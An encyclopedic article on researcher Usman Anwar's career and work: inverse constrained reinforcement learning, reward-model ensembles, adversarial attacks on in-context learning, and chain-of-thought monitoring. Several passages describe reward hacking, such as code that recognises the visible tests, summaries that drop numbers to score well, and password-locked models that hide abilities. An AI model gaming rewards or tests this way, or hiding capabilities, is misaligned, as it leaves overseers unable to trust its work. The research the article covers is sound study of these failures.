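# Usman Anwar: career and research in AI alignment

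## Career and research background

Usman Anwar is a machine learning researcher who works on the safety and alignment of AI systems. He did his early research at the Information Technology University in Lahore, Pakistan, and then moved to the University of Cambridge for a PhD under David Krueger, a deep learning researcher whose stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Anwar's best-known work is a survey from 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, in which he and 41 co-authors set out 18 open problems. Most of his other papers are smaller and more technical. (A senior police officer in the Pakistani province of Punjab has the same name. They are different people.)

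### The basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that takes actions, to collect as much reward as it can through trial and error. The reward is a number the designer assigns to what happens. For example, a simulated robot might gain a point for every metre it moves forward and lose ten when it falls. At first its legs move at random. The training algorithm makes the movements that earned points a little more likely, and after many thousands of attempts the robot can walk without anyone having programmed the movements.

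The robot ends up with a policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In words, part of the robot's policy might be "when the body tips left, move the left foot out". In practice, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the situation as numbers and outputs an action, so nobody can simply read the rule from it.

The reward is the weak point because it is only an attempt to express what a designer wants as a number. Reward hacking is scoring high on the stated reward while failing to do what the designer wanted. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) created a small example of this in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. (A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer.) They gave a model programming tasks, showed it two tests for each, and rewarded it whenever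 its code passed both. If the task is to sort a list, the model can write code that sorts any list, or code that recognises the two test lists and returns the expected answers. Both programs earn full reward, and their results differ only on a third test, which the model never sees.

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, then adapted to follow instructions. After the words "The capital of Pakistan is", it gives a high probability to "Islamabad". Without the adaptation, a model given a question may respond with more questions, as if continuing a quiz sheet. Developers often adapt the model using reinforcement learning, where the model is the agent, the text it writes is its action, and the reward is a score for that text. Anwar and colleagues treat a language model this way, as a policy for choosing actions. This helps explain how a researcher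 who began with simulated robots could move to language models without starting over.

Alignment has no single agreed definition. In the 2024 survey, it means that a system tries to behave as its developer intends. Lauro Langosco, another of Krueger's PhD students, defined it more broadly as building generally intelligent systems "that do what their operator wants them to do". His definition appeared in a 2022 biography published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research. For example, a developer might want faithful summaries of medical reports. One model leaves out a serious finding because it did not understand the term. Another understands the finding but leaves it out because readers give cheerful summaries better ratings. Both fall short of Langosco's definition because neither does what the operator wants. Only the second is misaligned under the survey's definition,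 since the first is just not good enough at the job.

### From Lahore to Cambridge

At the Information Technology University, Anwar worked with Shehryar Malik and Ali Ahmed. The three wrote *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with Alireza Aghasi. The paper presents a method for inferring unwritten rules from the behaviour of an expert who obeys them. It appeared in 2021 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. Anwar's home page lists him and Malik as equal first authors.

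Neither his home page nor the biographies his funders published list his earlier degrees, and no published interview with him has turned up.

Open Philanthropy gave Anwar £5,000 (about $6,526 at the time) for machine learning research in collaboration with Krueger. The published notice is undated, but it places the grant after April 2021, when Open Philanthropy had also funded Krueger. Anwar may have received the grant in the months before he enrolled at Cambridge, because Open Philanthropy described the work as a collaboration and did not mention a doctorate, but this is a guess from the wording.

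His PhD is in Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, a machine learning group within the engineering department. Neither his home page nor the funders' biographies give a start date, but he had probably begun by April 2022. That is the award date on Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for its 2022 class of eleven machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy introduced three of the eleven as "incoming" students, but Anwar as a PhD student at Cambridge.

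That fellowship has paid for much of his research since. Open Philanthropy set aside roughly $1.84 million over five years for the whole class, an estimate that depended on future tuition fees and exchange rates. Anwar and four others in the class also held Vitalik Buterin Fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The two funders split the cost of those five equally, so his two awards amount to one shared package of support. In April 2026 Anwar still named both as his funding.

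Open Philanthropy said that it chose people who wanted to make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI central to their research, and that it left them "a broad mandate" to decide which research was worth doing. The Future of Life Institute's *Usman Anwar* profile lists more specific topics: inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which directly continues his work in Lahore; impact regularizers, which penalize an agent for disturbing its surroundings more than the task requires; and generalization across distributions, which concerns how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. His research later moved far from these topics, which Open Philanthropy's terms, at least, allowed.

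By 2024 he was also advising newer researchers. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* page lists him as a mentor, along with Robert Kirk, who had worked with him on reward models, and Stephen Casper, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Anwar worked on the paper on chains of thought while at Qualcomm AI Research, the chip company's research arm, according to a footnote in the paper, which lists his affiliation as Cambridge. His four co-authors were all Qualcomm researchers. The footnote gives no dates or job title, and his home page does not mention the company, so it is unclear whether this was an internship or some other arrangement.

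### Krueger's group

Krueger came to Cambridge in 2021 after graduate work in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. The Long-Term Future Fund, in its report *May 2021*, listed up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at "David Krueger's new AI safety lab". Open Philanthropy gave another $250,000 over four years for his research. Anwar therefore joined a group that was still forming and that funders had chosen for its concern with AI risk.

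While at Cambridge, Krueger described the group's interests as reward modelling and "reward gaming" (also called reward hacking), the alignment of large general-purpose models, and how deep learning systems learn and generalize. The students' papers match this fairly well. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, for example, lists a 2022 paper with Joar Skalse, Krueger and others that formally defined reward hacking. Krasheninnikov also worked on "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so that researchers can check whether their tests reveal hidden abilities. In much of its research, the group starts with a way a system can fail and looks for the cause in how it was trained. Anwar's experiments on reward models and on learning from prompts take a similar approach.

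Krueger left for Canada in 2024. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* profile lists Krueger as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec institute for AI research. Krueger has since turned more towards public campaigning. Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit to organise the public around AI risk, in 2025 and took leave from the university for 2026.

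Anwar stayed at Cambridge rather than following Krueger, whom he still named as his supervisor in April 2026. Krasheninnikov also remained a Cambridge student under Krueger, with Rich Turner as a second adviser. Anwar's home page lists no second adviser, but it shows him working increasingly with people outside the group, at Qualcomm and elsewhere.

### Collaborators

Krueger co-authored five of the eight selected publications on Anwar's home page. The table leaves out the 2024 survey because its 42 authors are too many to include.

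| Subject | Year | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unstated constraints from an expert | 2021 | Shehryar Malik, Alireza Aghasi, Ali Ahmed |
| A version of that method that also tracks its own uncertainty | 2022 | Dimitris Papadimitriou, Daniel Brown |
| Using several reward models together | 2024 | Thomas Coste, Robert Kirk, David Krueger |
| How networks learn from examples in a prompt | 2024 | Johannes von Oswald, Louis Kirsch, David Krueger, Spencer Frei |
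| Planning inside a trained agent | 2025 | Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, David Krueger |
| Monitoring chains of thought | 2026 | Tim Bakker, Dana Kianfar, Cristina Pinneri, Christos Louizos |
| Hidden communication by AI systems | 2026 | Julianna Piskorz, David Krueger, Max Tegmark, Mihaela van der Schaar, Christian Schroeder de Witt and three others |

Reward models, in the third row, are networks trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer.

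Author lists are a rough guide to who did what, and those for the paper on planning conflict. Anwar lists himself and Thomas Bush as equal first authors, while Bush gives the order as Bush, Chung, Anwar and two others, with no mark of shared first authorship. Bush was then a research assistant in Krueger's group, working with Anwar and Chung, and has since started a doctorate at Oxford. The safest reading is that this was joint work in which Bush had at least an equal part, so it would be a mistake to call it Anwar's paper without qualification. The same applies to the work on reward models, where Thomas Coste is first author and Anwar second.

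Before leading the big survey, Anwar co-wrote an earlier one with many others. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, led by Stephen Casper, covers the weaknesses of training models with human judgements as the source of reward. Mila lists both surveys among Krueger's publications. Casper, Javier Rando, Tomasz Korbak, Peter Hase and Langosco also worked on both, so Anwar could draw on people who had already written a survey together when he led his own.

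### From communicating preferences to monitoring models

In 2022 Anwar described his interests as reinforcement learning, deep learning and cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with one another. According to the biography published by the Future of Life Institute, he was looking for ways people could communicate "rich human preferences and desires" to AI agents. He singled out two hard settings, planning with several agents at once and preferences that change over time. For example, the owner of a household robot might like clean floors but not want it to vacuum while the baby is asleep.

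Two years later, according to the ERA Fellowship's biography, Anwar's focus had shifted to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and to how agents trained by reinforcement learning generalize. Both topics concern what a network has learned. By April 2026, Anwar described his broad interest as AI safety and alignment and his recent focus as "chain-of-thought monitorability". In his two monitoring papers of that year, he and his co-authors study how well an overseer can use the text a language model writes to judge what the model is doing.

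Anwar's work has largely shifted from telling a system what people want to checking what the system does. None of the eight papers he selected for his home page is mainly about multi-agent planning or changing preferences, although he had picked out those cases in 2022. He gives no reason there for the change. The spread of language models must be part of the reason. In 2021 a researcher interested in unstated human wishes would naturally test ideas on simulated robots, but by 2026 the systems people worried about wrote text and code.

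Anwar's earlier and later work have more in common than this break might suggest. According to the 2022 biography, he also wanted to identify what makes human-aligned AI difficult to build, an aim broad enough to cover everything he has done since. Reward hacking also connects the two periods. Inferring an expert's unwritten rules is useful because a stated reward leaves things out, and exploiting those omissions is the kind of behavior an overseer hopes to catch in a model. Anwar's profile on the lab's site, *Usman Anwar*, still has the old wording about preferences and cooperative AI.

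In April 2026 Anwar was in the final year of his PhD and was inviting visitors to his home page to suggest what he should do next. The 22 October 2026 version of the paper on chains of thought still lists him at Cambridge, with a Cambridge email address. That is modest evidence of his affiliation at the end of the year, because authors often list the affiliation they had when they did the work.

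## Learning unstated constraints from an expert's behaviour

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anwar, Malik and colleagues ask how an agent could learn rules that its designer never wrote down. Their opening cartoon shows an agent that earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and it can get there by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is shorter, but in the real world a lion on it attacks anyone who tries to cross. The training simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there on the reward alone will take the lower bridge, and will do so in the real world too. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge.

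Someone watching the expert could infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge without knowing about the lion, because the expert gave up reward to take the longer route, and experts don't usually do that without a reason. The same reasoning applies to driving. A designer might reward a self-driving car for short journeys. That would be a sensible instruction for a human driver, who takes it for granted that they must still stop at red lights.

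### The problem in formal terms

A state *s* is the agent's situation, an action *a* is what it does there, and a trajectory τ is a whole sequence of states and actions, with total reward r(τ). The researcher has a simulator, the reward function and a set D of expert trajectories, but does not know C, the set of state-action pairs that the expert must avoid. An agent obeys the constraints if its policy gives every pair in C zero probability.

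In ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the constraints and the algorithm looks for the best policy that obeys them. The inverse problem is to infer the constraints from an expert's trajectories. Anwar and Malik's version covers only constraints that depend on the current state and action. It would not cover a rule such as "Don't cross the same bridge twice" unless the state included a record of earlier crossings.

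The method depends on knowing the reward. Without it, an observer couldn't tell whether an expert takes the upper bridge to avoid a lion or to enjoy the view. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most methods in the field take the reward as known because many combinations of reward and constraint would otherwise explain the same behaviour equally well.

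### Choosing the most likely constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already turned the intuition into a calculation. They model the expert as someone who usually picks better trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones:

p(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z if τ breaks no constraint, and 0 if it does.

β measures how reliably the expert chooses well. When β is zero, the expert acts at random, and as β grows, the expert approaches a perfect optimizer. Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

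Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the short route earns 10, the long route earns 8, and β is 1. If both routes are open, the expert takes the long one with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e¹⁰), or about 0.12, so the probability of ten long trips in a row is about 6 in 10 billion. If the short route is forbidden, the expert has to take the long one, and that probability is 1. The constraint makes the expert's behaviour far more likely, so it is the better explanation.

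The likelihood of N demonstrations is the product of their exp(β r(τ)) terms, divided by Z^N. If the constraints permit everything the expert did, they change the likelihood only through Z, which shrinks whenever a constraint removes a trajectory. The likelihood therefore rises most when a constraint removes high-reward trajectories that the expert could have taken but didn't.

The likelihood of the demonstrations keeps rising as more constraints are added. The set of constraints that maximizes this likelihood forbids every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, which makes it useless for identifying what is dangerous.

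Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time. Each candidate rules out a single state, action or feature of the environment. In every round, their algorithm adds the candidate that removes the most probability without contradicting a demonstration. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. The set this greedy method finds always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

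They tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It identified the obstacle but also wrongly flagged three clear patches of floor. In a simulated grid, it missed a forbidden diagonal move that led away from the goal, because demonstrations give little evidence of a rule against something people would rarely do anyway.

The greedy method needs a finite list of candidates and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A robot whose joints can take any angle has no finite list of candidates.

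### Replacing the list with a neural network

Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network, ζ (zeta), that takes in a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the action is permitted in that state, and a value near 0 means it is forbidden. The network can score state-action pairs that were not in its training data, so nobody has to list them.

Putting ζ into the likelihood and differentiating gives the direction in which to adjust the network:

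gradient = (average of ∇log ζ over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇log ζ over the agent's own trajectories).

The first term raises ζ wherever the expert goes, and the second lowers it wherever the agent goes. In the bridge example, the expert always takes the upper bridge, while an agent with no constraints takes it about one time in eight. Training therefore raises ζ on the upper bridge and lowers it on the lower one. The two terms cancel for steps that the expert and the agent take equally often, such as the first few.

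A network with limited data could still forbid everything the expert didn't do. The researchers therefore add a penalty for values below 1, which favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

After the network changes, the agent trains again under the new constraints. The algorithm penalises it for doing things that ζ marks as forbidden, and increases the penalty while violations exceed a small limit. Once the lower bridge is forbidden, the agent looks for the next best route. If the expert doesn't use that route either, the next update starts to forbid it too. Training alternates between the network and the agent for a fixed number of rounds, after which the agent should behave much like the expert.

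Retraining the agent is the slow part, so the researchers update ζ up to ten times for each round of agent training. After the first update, the agent's trajectories are out of date because they come from a policy trained under the old ζ. Importance weights correct for this by multiplying each step's contribution by the new value of ζ divided by the old one. If ζ for the lower bridge has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, each recorded crossing counts half as much.

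The correction gets less reliable as the difference between the two versions of ζ grows, because a few steps with large weights can outweigh the rest. The derivation also assumes that Z has hardly changed in the meantime. The algorithm therefore estimates the difference between the old and new policies and stops updating ζ early if that difference exceeds a set limit. When the researchers removed importance weights, early stopping or both on one of their simulated robots, performance got worse.

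The formula describes a somewhat random agent, which the training objective is supposed to produce by including a bonus for randomness with weight 1/β. But the paper's list of settings gives that weight as zero in every environment. So although the likelihood explains the algorithm's form, the agents in the experiments didn't train on quite the objective that the derivation calls for.

### What the experiments found

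The smallest test is about reward hacking. An agent drives around a rectangular track and gets 3 points each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. The designer wants it to drive clockwise. An agent trained on the reward alone steps back and forth on one dollar tile and outscores the expert, who does laps. In this test, the method had one 200-step expert demonstration to learn from.

The other two tests use standard simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. HalfCheetah has 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, while Ant has 113 and 8. Both robots earn reward for covering distance in any direction, and both can move backwards more easily than forwards. The researchers made everything more than 3 units behind the starting point off limits but did not give the agent this constraint. They gave the method 10 expert demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

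They compared their method with two simpler approaches. One was an ordinary classifier trained to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent. The other adapted generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a network learns to tell the agent from the expert while the agent trains to become indistinguishable. They also gave this version the known reward to make the comparison fairer.

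They ran each experiment with five random seeds on the track and ten on each robot. Their method and the GAIL version both reached the expert's level in every experiment, while the ordinary classifier did much worse. For just copying the expert on the same task, there was little reason to prefer the new method over the GAIL version.

The difference appeared when the researchers applied the constraints learned in the Ant experiment to two other agents, with five seeds each. One was an Ant with two disabled legs, and the other was a simple point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units, a path that runs into the forbidden region. Only the agents trained under the new method's constraints reached expert level. Agents trained under either rival method's constraints broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the rules, apparently because those constraints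 ruled out far too much.

The transfer of the learned constraints is the paper's best result, because a constraint is only worth separating from the rest of an expert's behaviour if someone can reuse it. An imitator needs new demonstrations for each new task, as *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out. The evidence is narrow, though, because both transfers involve the same straight boundary. For the point robot, the researchers also had to retrain ζ using only Ant's position, since the rest of Ant's state describes a body that the point robot doesn't have. In effect, they chose for the network which inputs mattered. On his home page, Anwar describes the learned constraints as "general", but the experiments support that claim less well than the claim that the constraints transfer.

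### Exceptions and accidents

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. Their formula is exact only in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They also consider only hard constraints, which allow no exceptions. The two limits are related, because if a gust of wind once blew the expert onto the lower bridge, a strict reading of the likelihood would rule out any constraint on that bridge, even if the expert carefully avoided it the rest of the time.

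In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) present a method for learning constraints that hold on average. In their example, a hard limit of 3 units of energy applies to every trip, while a soft limit permits a trip that uses 4 units if others use less. The method finds the best policy under the current constraint, then adjusts the constraint to raise the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. They prove that an idealized version ends up with the expert's behaviour, but the simpler version they run has no such guarantee.

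They also tested the 2021 method on four small problems: two 7-by-7 grids and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole. The table gives the mean squared error between the true and learned constraints, averaged over five random seeds.

| Environment | GAIL version | 2021 method | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
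| Cart, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The 2021 method also matched the expert's behaviour less closely than the GAIL version in three of the four environments. This surprised Gaurav and colleagues because the method can in theory learn any constraint of this kind. They suggest that the original paper demonstrated it only on simple constraints, and that it may need careful tuning for each new constraint.

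Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, and Gaurav and colleagues mostly kept the 2021 settings. Sensitivity to tuning is still a problem, because people using the method in practice don't know the true constraint and so can't check which settings recover it, as researchers can in experiments.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

The 2021 method also produces only a single best guess about the constraints, without estimating how uncertain that guess is. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) instead infer a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible set of constraints given the demonstrations.

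In the bridge example, suppose an observer initially thinks the short route is equally likely to be open or forbidden. After the expert takes the long route once, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the short route is forbidden at about 89%. After a second long trip, it is nearly 99%. A method that returns only the most likely answer would return "forbidden" in both cases, although after one trip there is still roughly a one in nine chance that the short route is open and the expert made a poor choice.

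A robot can use its uncertainty about the constraints to request demonstrations of the cases it is least sure about. A designer can also use that uncertainty to train a policy that stays safe under several plausible sets of constraints. The method also works in environments with randomness, with experts who don't always choose well, and with partial trajectories. A hierarchical version infers constraints separately in different parts of the environment and then combines them, which saves computation. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method infers constraints more accurately than earlier ones and produces safer policies as a result.

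However, the method has to compute a new policy at every step of the inference. Papadimitriou and Brown removed that requirement in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), where the method learns from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations. Liu and colleagues list the 2022 method as one for discrete problems, although Gaurav and colleagues credit an early version with handling continuous ones. If Liu and colleagues are right, the 2022 method represents uncertainty more faithfully than the 2021 method but does not handle the continuous settings that the 2021 paper had made possible.

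### Why one task may not be enough

More demonstrations of the same task can't resolve every uncertainty about the constraints. Suppose there is also a meadow behind the starting point, which the expert never enters because the goal is in the other direction. A constraint set that forbids the meadow and one that allows it fit the expert's behaviour almost equally well, and more trips to the same goal would hardly help to choose between them.

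*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by using demonstrations of experts doing different tasks in the same environment. A kitchen robot, for example, shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. An expert with an errand on the far side of the meadow would walk straight across it, which would show that crossing the meadow is allowed.

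They tested the idea with a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls but was penalised for it, and the method had to infer where the walls were from expert routes to ten goals. Given demonstrations for only one goal, it inferred extra walls that would have blocked the way to more than half of the ten goals. Learning a separate constraint for each goal and averaging the ten didn't work either. When they pooled all the demonstrations and learned a single constraint, they recovered approximately the true layout.

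Kim and colleagues also show that identifying a constraint exactly generally takes as many suitably different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is impractical for any realistic robot. They therefore settle for a weaker guarantee: if new tasks resemble the ones already seen, enough tasks will give a constraint under which the agent is, on average, nearly as safe and as successful as the expert. In the 2021 transfer experiments, Ant was rewarded for running away from the origin in any direction, which favoured going wherever the constraint allowed. An expert with a narrower task would have revealed much less about the constraint.

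### Where the field stands

The 2021 paper's title has become the name of a small field. In the table of methods in Liu and colleagues' survey, the paper's method is the earliest for continuous states and actions. Later entries handle randomness, incomplete demonstrations and multiple agents. The survey also discusses applications in driving, robot control and sports analytics.

Some newer work examines how much to trust a learned constraint. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the user chooses a confidence level, and the algorithm learns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. It can also indicate whether the user needs more demonstrations. The method has a similar aim to the work of Anwar, Papadimitriou and Brown, and it works in continuous settings.

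*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the more basic question of whether constraints need their own methods. It objects that learning constraints takes three interlocking layers of optimization, and considers whether an ordinary method for inferring rewards could work instead, with the constraints added to the reward as penalties.

On a single task this could work well. In the bridge example, a penalty of 12 on the short route would lower its value from 10 to −2, and the expert modelled earlier would then take it about once in 22,000 trips. But if a new task made the short route worth 30, it would still be worth 18 after the penalty, against 8 for the long route, and the agent would cross the bridge and meet the lion. A hard constraint would keep the bridge closed whatever the reward. Treating constraints as penalties in the reward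 may therefore be fine for copying an expert, but it is riskier for the kind of reuse that gave the 2021 paper its best result.

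## Experiments on reward models, in-context learning and planning

The method that Anwar worked on in Lahore takes the reward as given and infers what the reward leaves out. Language models often have no such reward, because nobody can write a formula for how good an answer is, so developers use a reward model's scores instead. At Cambridge, Anwar helped test what happens when training optimizes too hard for those scores.

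### Pushing a reward model too far

People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73%.

A reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like the ones people compared. If people tended to choose longer answers because those contained more information, training against the reward model might first make answers more informative, and later only make them longer. In that later stage, called overoptimization, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

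Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether using several reward models together could prevent overoptimization. They needed a measure of real quality to detect it, but asking people to rate millions of answers would cost far too much. Instead, they used a setup from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized against the small models and tracked the gold model's score. Because human raters often agree only 60–75% of the time, the researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped.

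Each ensemble usually had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three reward models give one answer 9, 3 and 3, and another answer 4, 4 and 4. The first answer wins on the mean, 5 to 4, because of a single high score, but the second wins on the lowest score, 4 to 3. Taking the lowest score is cautious because an answer has to score well with every model, so exploiting one model's errors isn't enough. However, a very good answer loses if just one model underrates it. Subtracting a multiple of the variance penalizes disagreement between the models. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer gets 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and the second stays at 4.

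They first tried these methods on best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward models pick one. They sampled up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

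In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model eliminated the rest without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance was worse.

The experiment used a neural network in place of human raters, who could not have judged 12.5 million answers. But the network's preferences may be easier for another network to learn than a person's. The experiment is good evidence that ensembles help when reward models make different mistakes. It gives much less evidence about how often large reward models trained on real human judgements make the same mistakes.

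### Mistakes that reward models share

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models doesn't help when all of them score a bad answer highly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues looked for such cases in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, made five reward models from each, and repeated this at three sizes. This let them compare ensembles built on one pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, with ensembles built on five. They used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks.

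In a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, pretraining an ensemble's reward models separately improved the results. The chosen summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single large reward model.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. In the human data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the model learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near their training data, but that far from it every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Coste and colleagues'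 claim that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling therefore holds for their setup but not in general.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit mathematically. Suppose each of J reward models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

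σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If ρ is 0.5, five models cut the variance to 60% of a single model's, and a thousand models cut it only to about 50%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect the shared part of the error from the scores alone. If every model overrates padding by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if padding were worth two points.

In their main test, five automated judges chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. Taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement each found a correct answer for 10.8% of problems, while the plain mean did so for 10.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The five judges together still did about 3 percentage points better than single judges. The model attempting the problems was very weak, so this test could easily miss a modest effect, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found that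 the mean usually did as well as any other method. The evidence for using several reward models now seems stronger than the evidence for combining them cautiously.

Other researchers have reduced the computation ensembles need or tried alternatives. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three scoring outputs performs about as well as three full reward models. Developers can also retrain a reward model on fresh comparisons as the language model changes, which Coste and colleagues did not try. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that each round of retraining reduced overoptimization, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

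### Learning from examples in a prompt

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) examines what procedure a network uses to learn from examples in its prompt, and how easily someone can mislead it. Anwar is the first author.

The task is linear regression. A hidden rule multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With one input number, the examples "2 gives 6" and "5 gives 15" imply that 4 gives 12. In the experiments, each input had 20 numbers, and each prompt contained 40 examples followed by a new input. Every prompt had a new rule, so the network had to work out the answer from the examples instead of memorizing it.

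The researchers then let an attacker alter some of the examples to make the network output a particular wrong number. They began with a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Earlier work had shown that this network learns to do roughly one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a rule to data by small corrections. Starting from weights of zero, one step gives the prediction

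ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where x is the new input, the N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the examples and η is the step size. Each example adds its own term to the sum, and nothing limits how large a term can be. Anwar and colleagues proved that changing a single example is enough to produce any output the attacker wants. An ordinary average has the same weakness, since one extreme value can move it anywhere.

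Larger transformers, built like the language model GPT-2, were also fragile. An attacker could usually bring the output close to a chosen target by changing the input in one example, but generally had to alter several examples when changing only the answers. Adding layers did not consistently protect the models. Longer prompts helped when the attacker altered a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker altered a fixed share of the prompt's examples.

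Adversarial training, or training on attacked prompts, worked much better. After 500,000 ordinary training steps, another 100,000 on attacked prompts protected a network about as well as using attacked prompts from the beginning. Networks trained against attacks that altered three examples also resisted attacks that altered seven. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts only slightly, while training against altered answers reduced it somewhat more. This is encouraging because statisticians have long found it hard to design regression methods that withstand this kind of tampering. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) has since added theory for another simple kind of data.

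The researchers also used the attacks to compare networks. If two networks use the same procedure, an attack designed for one should produce the same wrong answer in the other. Attacks transferred well among networks with three or six layers but poorly among larger ones, even when the larger networks had the same design and training and differed only in their random seed. Attacks also transferred poorly between the GPT-2-style networks and gradient descent and least squares, two textbook methods that earlier researchers had proposed as explanations of how transformers solve this task.

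Two networks can therefore agree on ordinary prompts and behave very differently on unusual ones, so an explanation of how one trained network learns in context may not hold for another. But Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the test is indirect. The networks might run different procedures, or the same procedure with different internal settings.

The task also differs greatly from what deployed language models do, since they learn from text and draw on far more than the examples in a prompt. The attacker in the study could see the network's weights, which users of a commercial model normally can't. The study shows that a network can learn from examples without spotting bad ones, but the effects probably won't be the same size in deployed models.

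### Plans inside a game-playing network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examined a network's internal activity directly. The paper lists Bush as first author, followed by Chung and Anwar as equal contributors. Bush lists the paper as an oral presentation at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls and floor. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is "model-free", which means its designers gave it no model of how the game responds to moves and no procedure for searching ahead, yet it plays well. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to plan or just had good habits.

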